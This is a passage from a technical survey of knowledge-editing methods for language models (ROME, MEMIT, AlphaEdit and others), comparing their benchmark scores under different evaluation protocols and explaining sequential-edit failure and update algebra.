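Judgments of consistency and fluency diverged in one example, where the false fact was that Tirana's twin city is Shanghai and the prompt asked what language people in the twin city speak. ROME's passage digressed into China's economic slowdown and the falling yuan. All three raters judged it the most consistent but found the fine-tuned model's passage the most fluent.

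Generated text can be consistent with an edited fact and still be inaccurate. After an edit changed ice hockey player Marián Hossa's sport to baseball, the model generated a passage complaining about his fastball and calling him the first African-American in the big leagues. All three raters ranked this passage first for both consistency and fluency. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

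### From one edit to 10,000

To test MEMIT, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J with sets of CounterFact facts in 17 sizes, from one fact to 10,000. ROME applied the facts one after another. MEND combined the gradients of all the facts and passed them through its hypernetwork together.

ROME was degrading by 32 edits, for reasons related to repeated editing. MEND worked for one edit but declined rapidly from six edits and lost all efficacy before 1,000. MEMIT performed best on long lists of edits. On short lists, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific.

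*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), a small re-test with 120 edits, partly supports that last result. On GPT-2 XL, ROME generalised better than MEMIT (80% against 45%) but was less specific (86% against 99%). The two methods were nearly level on LLaMA2-7B, so ROME's advantage on short lists of edits evidently depends on the model.

The next table gives the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits. Fine-tuning here uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which the team tuned only for this number of edits.

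| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 67.6 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 23.1 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
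| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 23.7 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 82.0 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

MEMIT wrote nearly all of the facts, and the models still recalled most of them when the prompts were reworded. Specificity fell by about ten points on both models, more than twice the drop from a single ROME edit on GPT-J. MEND's high specificity is weak evidence of precise editing, because by this point it was leaving the model almost unchanged.

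Each test compares two objects, so a model that no longer distinguishes between them will rank the right one higher about half the time. ROME's results near 50% therefore do not mean that half of the edits worked. The generated text supports this reading, since consistency fell to 3.3, compared with 29.4 for the unedited model. Fluency fell only to 589.6, presumably because varied nonsense also has high entropy. Yet the combined score is more than twice as high for this damaged model as for the unedited one. It is higher still, at 67.6, for a fine-tuned model whose writing had collapsed into repetition.

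The team repeated the test with 10,000 true facts from zsRE, where the correct answer has to be the model's top prediction.

| Editor (GPT-J) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 42.1 |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% | 20.0 |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% | 50.7 |

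MEMIT's score of 50.7 is close to the practical maximum of 52.6, which an editor would score with perfect efficacy and generalisation if it left specificity at the unedited model's 27.0%. ROME's failure is clear here because a broken model can't get half of these questions right by chance.

Meng and colleagues also tried two practical cases on GPT-J. They edited in the winners of the November 2022 US elections for Congress and state governor, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. They then added the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%. The model still put about one star in seven in the wrong constellation, so editing can be less reliable than it was on CounterFact, where the scores were near-perfect.

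### Relations that were hard to edit

Results varied by kind of fact. Meng and colleagues edited 300 facts from each of the 27 CounterFact relations with at least 300 records. MEMIT had a better combined score than fine-tuning and MEND on every relation, but all three editors had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. On this relation, and on the one between products and the companies that own them, MEMIT also had to give up some specificity to gain generalisation. The MEMIT paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the neighbours in the sport test are other athletes in the same sport, whose keys may be unusually similar to the edited athlete's.

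When the team combined two relations in lists of up to 700 facts, MEMIT's score was close to the average of its scores on the two relations separately. This was true both for pairs with similar subjects or objects (a person's citizenship and place of work) and for pairs with different ones (a person's citizenship and a country's official language). The difficulty of editing a list therefore seems to depend on which relations it contains, not on how varied it is.

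### Limits of the scores

CounterFact's success rates depend heavily on using a two-way comparison. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edits in three ways. They edited GPT-J with 2,048 CounterFact records in batches of 16. They tested MEMIT, LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to the weights, and two methods that only add facts to the prompt. One adds the whole batch, and the other retrieves the four most relevant facts.

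| Editor | Probability comparison | Top prediction | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| Whole batch in prompt | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Retrieved facts in prompt | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors when the test compares two probabilities, last when the wanted answer must be the top prediction, and third when it must appear in 20 tokens of generated text. The figures seem to pool all kinds of test prompt, including neighbours, since the unedited model already scores 61.4% when two probabilities are compared. The unedited model often fails to rank a neighbour's true object first, and no editor should be expected to fix that, so MEMIT's 31.2% does not mean that two-thirds of its edits failed. Pooling is less likely to explain the change in ranking, because every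 editor was tested on the same prompts.

Scoring generated text also introduces errors. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found false matches, particularly in longer outputs. In one, the question was where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The model's answer was the Italian Parliament, but the scoring program counted it as a success because "Rome" appeared later as a place of birth.

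*Moir* distinguishes the stricter rule in the ROME code, which requires every token of an answer to be correct, from a common alternative that averages over tokens. Under the alternative, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. If the answer is "San Francisco", a model can earn partial credit for predicting "Francisco" after being given "San", even if it would never have produced "San" itself.

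The two-way comparison is still used, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes it as the standard protocol. *SUIT* (2025) instead bases its main CounterFact results on exact matches in generated text, on the grounds that an edit is useful only if it appears in what the model writes.

Specificity scores miss different kinds of damage on the two test sets. On zsRE, which uses random unrelated questions, plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity by only one point, compared with almost 38 on CounterFact. zsRE does detect severe damage, such as ROME's drop to 0.9% after 10,000 edits, but it doesn't distinguish a careful single edit from a careless one.

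CounterFact's neighbour prompts are much more sensitive, but they never mention the edited subject, and the score compares only two objects. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that such a test can miss side effects of an edit. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. Once a text had mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely, which a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" would not reveal.

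The CounterFact+ test set puts the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt. The table gives the share of neighbour prompts that GPT-J passed after single edits.

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Part of the drop comes from the prompt, which now contains the new object and lowers even the unedited model's score. But ROME and MEMIT lose more than twice as many points as the unedited model. The effect is even stronger on GPT-2 XL, where ROME scores 14% and the unedited model scores 52%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions over the whole vocabulary. On GPT-J, adding the edited statement raised this divergence about fivefold for ROME and more than tenfold for MEMIT, but less than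 twofold for constrained fine-tuning.

This side effect fits the way the value search works, because its loss does not penalise a vector for promoting the new object when a later sentence is about something else. Attention can then carry the signal from "Louvre" to the end of an unrelated sentence. Constrained fine-tuning avoids most of this, but only by making edits that fail on half of the paraphrases.

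## Results under free generation, reasoning and follow-up questions

Most of the scores so far come from tests in which the edited model does not write its own answer. CounterFact compares two probabilities, and many later tests on zsRE supply most of the answer's tokens. A user reads whatever the model writes, and may then ask something that depends on the new fact. ROME and MEMIT do worse under those conditions, by an amount that depends on the model, the grading and the question.

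### Teacher forcing and fixed answer length

In teacher forcing, the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer before it predicts each new one. The technique comes from training, where it stops an early mistake from spoiling the rest of an example, but in a test it hides the effect such a mistake would have on the rest of the answer.

Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, and count each word as one token. Under free generation, the edited model answers "Albert Einstein", and a user would see that wrong name. Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "Albert" as a miss, replaces it with "Wilhelm" and asks for the next token. The model now gives "Conrad", and after "Wilhelm Conrad" it gives "Röntgen", which it might well have done without any edit. It therefore still scores two out of three.

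Over many edits the gap can be large. If the model gets the opening token right 40% of the time, and each later token right 95% of the time once the earlier ones are correct, the two ways of scoring give

average over tokens = (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 77%

whole answer correct = 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 36%

This inflation occurs only when a test gives partial credit. If every token must be right and the model always picks its most probable token, teacher forcing does not change the score, because the model would have written any passing answer unaided. According to *Moir*, the ROME code uses this stricter rule, so partial credit does not explain ROME's original zsRE scores.

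Under both rules, the test also usually stops after as many tokens as the correct answer has, so a model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeats the name indefinitely gets full marks.

### The same edits under two protocols

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these conventions matter. They built a test set, QAEdit, of 19,249 questions with true answers from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on the questions it had answered incorrectly, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, and made each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

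The old protocol prompts the model with the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the answer to the correct length and averages over tokens. The realistic protocol adds task instructions to the prompt, lets the model generate its own tokens until it stops naturally, and uses another language model to grade the answer. The table gives reliability on Llama-3-8b under the old protocol and then the realistic one. "ROME" here is the corrected R-ROME, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. WISE and GRACE keep edits in added memory modules instead of overwriting the original weights.

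| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6% → 82.0% | 99.9% → 87.7% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 98.2% → 80.3% | 99.8% → 88.2% | 96.7% → 64.9% |
| FT-M | 100% → 70.6% | 100% → 91.6% | 100% → 56.0% |
| WISE | 85.9% → 9.1% | 80.7% → 21.2% | 91.0% → 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% → 3.6% | 100% → 0.8% | 99.9% → 1.8% |

The paper reports that editors succeed 38.5% of the time on QAEdit, instead of about 96%. The 38.5% is an average over six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, and GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%) lower it. On the same model, ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, which are poor results for methods with near-perfect published scores but well above the average. The realistic protocol doesn't always produce lower scores. On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME's score on Llama-3 rose from 42.2% to 49.1%.

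Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the protocol separately, using Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in a table where each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model writes its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
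| Another model grades the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Answer ends naturally | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by 8 points and MEMIT's by 12. Letting the model continue past the answer lowers them by 23 and 18, although making the changes in a different order might divide the losses differently. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often gave the target and then kept writing. Some repeated it, and others added something irrelevant or false. Asked about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model should have answered "April 1st" but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

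The last row therefore combines models that don't produce the new fact with models that produce it but can't finish the answer properly. A user would object to both faults, but only the first means that the edit failed. Instructions in the prompt helped the models stop. Without them, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when answers could run on, and FT-M's fell from 100% to 20.2%.

### Single edits on newer models

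Ren and colleagues also had edited models generate free-form answers of up to 50 tokens for ordinary models and 1,024 for a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before answering. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each answer had the same meaning as the target. Its judgments matched those of human graders in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

For comparison, He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, included Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a retrieval method that leaves the weights unchanged. SCR stores every new fact as text and looks for relevant ones when a question arrives. If it finds any, it puts them in the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers from the question alone. The table shows single edits on zsRE.

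| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| | ROME | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% |
| | SCR | 85.0% | 84.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | ROME | 57.4% | 51.9% | 7.7% |
| | MEMIT | 32.6% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| | SCR | 70.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | ROME | 68.5% | 45.4% | 5.5% |
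| | SCR | 49.3% | 58.4% | 34.7% |

The DeepSeek results come from 100 facts. ROME's paraphrase score is six points higher than its reliability, which could easily be chance, but the gap between ROME and SCR is too large to be chance. ROME and MEMIT did far better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with reliability of about 80%, but portability was still only 9% for ROME and 13% for MEMIT.

Ren and colleagues conclude that SCR beats every parameter editor in all the conditions they tested. That holds for the average of their four measures, but on Qwen3-14B a single ROME edit scored 19 points higher than SCR on reliability. SCR's advantage is clearer and more consistent in portability, where it leads by a wide margin on every model in the table.

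With 1,000 stored facts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR's reliability rose from 76% when it retrieved one fact to 91% when it retrieved five. Portability never exceeded 48%, so the model still got more than half of the follow-up questions wrong, even with the new fact in its prompt. After ten edits, a MEMIT-edited model with retrieval reached 91% reliability, compared with 97% for the unedited model with retrieval.

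The gap was also wide for events, which involve several facts at once. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each event into triples for the parameter editors. On questions about what followed from an event, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.1% before editing, 17.4% with ROME and 43.6% with SCR.

The evidence on side effects conflicts. One ROME edit to the DeepSeek model lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3.0%, but Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits. Although they used the corrected version of ROME, this probably doesn't explain so large a difference, because the fault in the original code ruined fewer than one edit in 250 on the models where researchers counted.

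### How a reasoning model loses an edit

ROME's reliability on the DeepSeek model is less than half its reliability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In transcripts that Ren and colleagues published, the DeepSeek model starts from the new answer and then abandons it, which partly explains the gap.

One edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis from Hercules to "Hornax". The edited model began its answer with "Hornax" but explained it as the Latin name for the constellation Hercules. It then wrote that Hornax must be the star, since the question asked for a constellation, and finally gave the original answer, Hercules.

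Another edit changed the spouse of Atreus, a king in Greek myth, to Darius III. The model stated this and even described Atreus as a Persian king, which fit the marriage. It then identified Atreus as a Greek name, named the founder of the Persian Empire, and ended by saying that no spouse could be verified. A third edit set the father of Eteocles, who is Oedipus in the myth, to Dagobert. The model wrote "Dagobert? Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. All three edits would probably have passed a test of the next token.

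This may happen because the main loss term in ROME's value search makes the new object likely directly after the edit prompt, and no term covers the sentences that follow. The weights still encode that Atreus was Greek. The more the model writes, the more likely it is to state a fact that contradicts the edit, and a model trained to check its work will tend to act on the contradiction.

There is also evidence that the old fact survives the edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines models that give the new answer to one prompt but revert to the old answer for another. It traces the reversion partly to attention heads in later layers that still carry the original knowledge. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit overrides a stored fact without removing it.

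The false facts in these tests make the results worse. A model that rejects a marriage between Atreus and Darius III is reasoning well, but the benchmark marks it wrong. A true update would conflict with less of the model's existing knowledge. Free generation remains a problem even when the answers are true, as ROME's results of 55.5% to 69.1% on QAEdit show.

Reasoning can also help a model apply an edit. ROME's portability was twice as high on the DeepSeek model as on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (18% against 9%), even though its reliability there was much lower. Writing out intermediate steps may let a model draw inferences from the new object when its reasoning doesn't lead it to reject that object.

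### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the other facts that the edit should change. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits with six kinds of tests. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example | Wanted result |
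|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's sibling Tyka Nelson | Still a sibling |
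| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

Some of these tests are much harder than others for an editor that works at the subject's last token. An alias may well produce a similar key, but the question about Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the edited key may not arise at all. Logical generalisation includes reversed relations, and edits of this kind rarely carry over to them.

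Cohen and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT-J generalised much less well when the subject was famous, scoring 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for subjects of heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They expected edits to well-known subjects to require more changes, because the model has seen more facts about them. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and putting the new fact in the prompt scored higher than every parameter editor on the benchmark overall.

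The problem persists in more recent models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports results for 100 MEMIT edits to facts about popular subjects, made one at a time.

| Model | Edits that took | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 44% | 19% | 45% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99% | 6% | 39% | 41% |

The last three columns count only successful edits, so the two models were tested on different sets of questions, and a direct comparison would be biased against Qwen2.5. In both models, an edit that passes its own test usually fails to carry over to logically implied facts. Both models scored 100% on aliases.

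### Chains of facts

Longer chains make the same weakness more obvious. Suppose somebody moves the Space Needle to Paris and asks for the official language of the country where it stands. The answer requires three steps:

Space Needle → Paris → France → French

The edit changes only the first step. The model already stores the facts that Paris is in France and that French is the official language there. But it normally retrieves facts about Paris at the token "Paris", which doesn't occur in the question. The edit makes "Paris" a likely output, but this helps little if the signal arrives after the middle layers that would have retrieved "France". The model may also have stored directly that the Space Needle is in the United States, and the edit doesn't change that fact.

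*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a test set of such questions, each with two to four steps. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 cases when the prompt encourages the model to write out its steps.

| Length of the chain | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 37.3% | 23.3% |
| Three steps | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Four steps | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| All questions | 19.9% | 11.8% |

With ROME, accuracy fell from 23.7% on questions that depended on one edited fact to 5.0% on questions that depended on four. With MEMIT, it fell from 16.7% to 3.5%.

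Prompting the model to write out the steps should help because "Paris" then appears in the text, and the model can continue from it as from any other mention of the city. Without such prompting, the comparisons in *K-Edit* (2025) imply that GPT-J answers about 7.6% of the questions correctly after editing with ROME and 8.1% with MEMIT. Both figures are far below the 43.4% that unedited GPT-J answers correctly when the original facts apply, which *K-Edit* treats as a rough ceiling.

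The position of the edited fact in the chain presumably matters too. If a question asks for the city of "the tower that John Graham helped design", it doesn't name the subject, so the model must retrieve "Space Needle" before the edit can have any effect. In their study of rank-one editing, He and colleagues therefore separated 240 two-step questions that use the edited fact in the first step from 359 that use it in the second. They also scored each step separately, so that they could trace a wrong final answer to the edited fact, the unedited fact or the combination of the two.

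On newer versions of the test set, *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) reports accuracies of 1.63% to 12.37% for ROME and 2.09% to 13.23% for MEMIT, depending on the setting.

### Surface compliance

An edited model that gives the new answer in free generation may still not choose it when the old answer is also an option. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this surface compliance. They use a multiple-choice question to ask the model to choose, from its own memory, between its original answer and the edited one. One version adds an "uncertain" option.

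One test used 1,000 zsRE facts to compare three recent editors, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit belongs to the same family as MEMIT but restricts its updates to directions that leave other stored knowledge unchanged. RLEdit trains a network to produce updates, and UltraEdit computes them without such training. The test did not include ROME or MEMIT.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, graded by a model | New answer chosen |
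|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit largely passes. RLEdit and UltraEdit hardly change the model's choice, although both look successful under teacher forcing. Comparing probabilities is misleading in the same way. On average, RLEdit raised the log-probability of the new answer to 8.17 above that of the old one, which makes the new answer thousands of times as likely as the old one if these are natural logarithms.

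Gu and colleagues infer that these editors imitate the target without changing what the model believes. That conclusion is strong given how noisy the test is. The unedited model changes its original answer in a third of cases, even though the researchers kept only facts on which it had answered consistently. A multiple-choice question also puts the old answer in the prompt, which may itself reactivate the old association. The results do show that whether an edit holds can depend heavily on the form of the question.

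Whether an edited model gives the new answer can also depend on the surrounding text. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the original answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. They also replaced the 1,000 new facts with different false ones and then restored them. Afterward, the AlphaEdit model chose the right answers 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the original edit.

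*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) varies the meaning of prompts in controlled ways and measures how uncertain the model becomes. Least-squares editors and other weight-updating methods consistently increased that uncertainty, including where existing benchmarks showed no problem.

### How much to ask of one edit

Free generation is a fair test because it checks the edited fact in the form a user would see. ROME and MEMIT do better on it than many newer methods, with reliability above 80% on zsRE and CounterFact for Llama-3-8b. Realistic scoring also reverses some rankings, since GRACE and WISE had previously looked as good as ROME, or nearly as good. Yang and colleagues still consider parameter editing worth pursuing, and Ren and colleagues say their findings are not a wholesale rejection of it.

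It is more debatable whether an edit should also have ripple effects, meaning changes to related facts. ROME changes what one matrix returns for one key, and its formula doesn't account for the consequences of the new fact. For a false fact, it isn't clear which consequences should follow. If the Space Needle is in Paris, Seattle might have hosted the 1962 World's Fair without it, or the fair might have moved too. Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edit. The problem is less serious for true updates, since someone who corrects the name of a company's chief executive can reasonably expect the model to know whom that person works for.

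An editor can write some of a edited fact's consequences into the model as additional edits. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find them and focuses on logical generalisation, which it describes as the hardest kind of ripple effect. K-Edit also edits related facts, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on multi-step questions to 14.5%, nearly double the figures for ROME and MEMIT. When the model wrote out its reasoning steps, however, K-Edit did slightly worse than ROME.

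Newer editors have improved direct recall far more than reasoning. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StableEdit, which keeps working over very long series of edits. After 20,000 edits, Mistral-7B scored 78.9% on efficacy and 37.2% on multi-step reasoning. When StableEdit ran without its normalisation step, the model scored 39.1% and 29.9%, almost exactly as it did before editing. The edits therefore added about 40 points to recall and 7 to reasoning. Even the recall figures may be too high, because they look like teacher-forced scores. On zsRE with LLaMA-3, Ma and colleagues report 90.1% for UltraEdit, close to the 89.9% that Gu and colleagues measured with teacher forcing and far above the 58.5% they measured without it.

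## What happens when edits are applied one after another

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in one batch, but new facts rarely arrive all at once. Keeping a model up to date means editing it repeatedly, each time changing weights that earlier edits have already changed. This damages the model much more than a single batch does. In the 2022 tests, ROME's performance was already degrading by 32 edits. Later work has tried to find out why and whether a better update rule can prevent it.

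### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. They used four random lists of 1,000 CounterFact facts for ROME and a list of 2,000 for MEMIT on GPT-J. No subject appeared twice, so no edit should have overwritten another. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model still recalled and how well it did on four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

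They avoided zsRE because about 70% of the facts successfully edited in question form did not show up when the model completed a sentence instead. One edit set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, but GPT-2 XL still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

Sequential edits damaged the model in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and facts about neighbouring subjects. Then it suddenly lost almost everything, including the ability to take new edits. With ROME, this collapse came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on which list was used.

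| | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of new edits | 100% | 100% until the collapse | Below 100% until the collapse |
| Forgetting of earlier edits | Very high | High | Low |
| Loss on language tasks | High | High | Low |
| Sudden collapse | Not observed | After 100 to 1,000 edits | After about 1,400 edits |

When edits were applied one after another, models edited with MEMIT lost roughly a third as many facts as those edited with ROME. MEMIT also did little harm to performance on language tasks, but only in GPT-J. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

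The two collapses seem to have different causes. The ROME edits that broke a model also broke a fresh copy. There, they moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. These look like the single-edit collapses that researchers later traced to ROME's code, so they provide little evidence about sequential editing. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse was harmless on a fresh copy. The edited layers had been moving steadily away from their original weights for 1,400 edits before the distance rose sharply. Gupta and colleagues think such layers eventually become incompatible with the rest of the network, which the edits leave unchanged.

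Ren and colleagues found the same kind of collapse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they graded free answers to zsRE questions. The table gives reliability after different numbers of edits. The last column is for the full test set of more than 1,000 facts.

| Editor | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
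| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |

MEMIT's score fell abruptly, from 71% after 500 edits to zero after 1,000. ROME's score ended below 1% even on the larger models Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B.

### Why the changes pile up

When MEMIT writes one fact at a time into a single layer, its update for edit number t, with key k and residual r, is

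Δ = r kᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ limits the disturbance to the original keys, but the formula has no term for the keys of edits 1 to t − 1. If all the edits were applied in one batch, KKᵀ would include those keys.

The two-entry example from the earlier sections, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and a first edit with key k₁ = (1, 1), shows the effect. Suppose a second edit has key k₂ = (0, 1). MEMIT's update closes half of the second edit's residual, but because the keys overlap, it also shifts the output for the first key by the same amount. Including k₁k₁ᵀ in the inverse, to give (C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ)⁻¹, would protect the first edit better by reducing this shift to 0.29 of the residual, but it would also weaken the second edit, which would close only 0.36 of its residual.

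Without that protection, each edit disturbs the weights slightly, and nothing moves them back toward their original values. Larger weights can also produce larger keys and residuals for the next edit, which can make the weights grow further.

### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, protects both the original keys and the past edits. For the original keys it uses a projection matrix P, which keeps only the directions that those keys do not use, so that PK₀ = 0. Any update that ends in P leaves the output for every original key unchanged. For the past edits, it adds their keys, the columns of a matrix Kₚ, to the inverse:

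Δ = r kᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + kkᵀP + λI)⁻¹

C₀ no longer appears because P now serves the same purpose. The constant λ, 10 by default, keeps the inverse stable and limits the size of the update.

Suppose the original keys all lie along the first of two directions, so P = diag(0, 1). If W is the identity, k = (1, 1), the target is (1, 3), λ = 1 and there are no past edits, the update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged and raises the second output for k from 1 to 2, halfway to its target of 3.

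In real models, the original keys use every direction at least a little, which is the only reason ROME can invert C. Because no direction is completely unused, AlphaEdit has to treat barely used directions as unused, which makes its protection approximate.

Among the editors that rewrote the original weights in Ren and colleagues' tests, only AlphaEdit still worked after the full zsRE sequence. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it had 69.5% reliability and 55.5% generalisation, but only 8.6% portability. Locality, which here is evidently the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, fell from 14.3% to 8.4%.

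AlphaEdit did much worse on a set of false facts about popular subjects, where reliability was 30.5% and locality fell from 30.2% to 1.3%. Its results also depend on the model. With Llama-2-13B, reliability on zsRE was only 28.1%, and Ren and colleagues could not get AlphaEdit to work on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. But 100 AlphaEdit edits to the DeepSeek reasoning model hardly changed its average on five mathematics benchmarks (53.5% before, 53.1% after), while 100 ROME edits reduced the average to zero.

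### A sequential update that equals a batch

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sequential and batch editing on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. When they edited CounterFact facts one at a time, AlphaEdit lasted longer than MEMIT, but both had failed by about 2,000 edits. A single batch of 10,000 facts still worked, so the number of facts alone can't explain the failure. The team then asked whether a sequential editor could match the batch result exactly.

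It can, and the algebra is short. With all residuals measured from the original weights W₀, MEMIT's batch update for the first t facts is

Δₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹, where Aₜ = C₀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and Bₜ = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ

Each new edit adds one term to A and one to B, so

ΔₜAₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ

Replacing Aₜ₋₁ with Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ and multiplying by the inverse of Aₜ gives

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

The editor stores a few fixed-size matrices without keeping a list of past facts. Liu and colleagues derive corresponding rules for AlphaEdit and EMMET.

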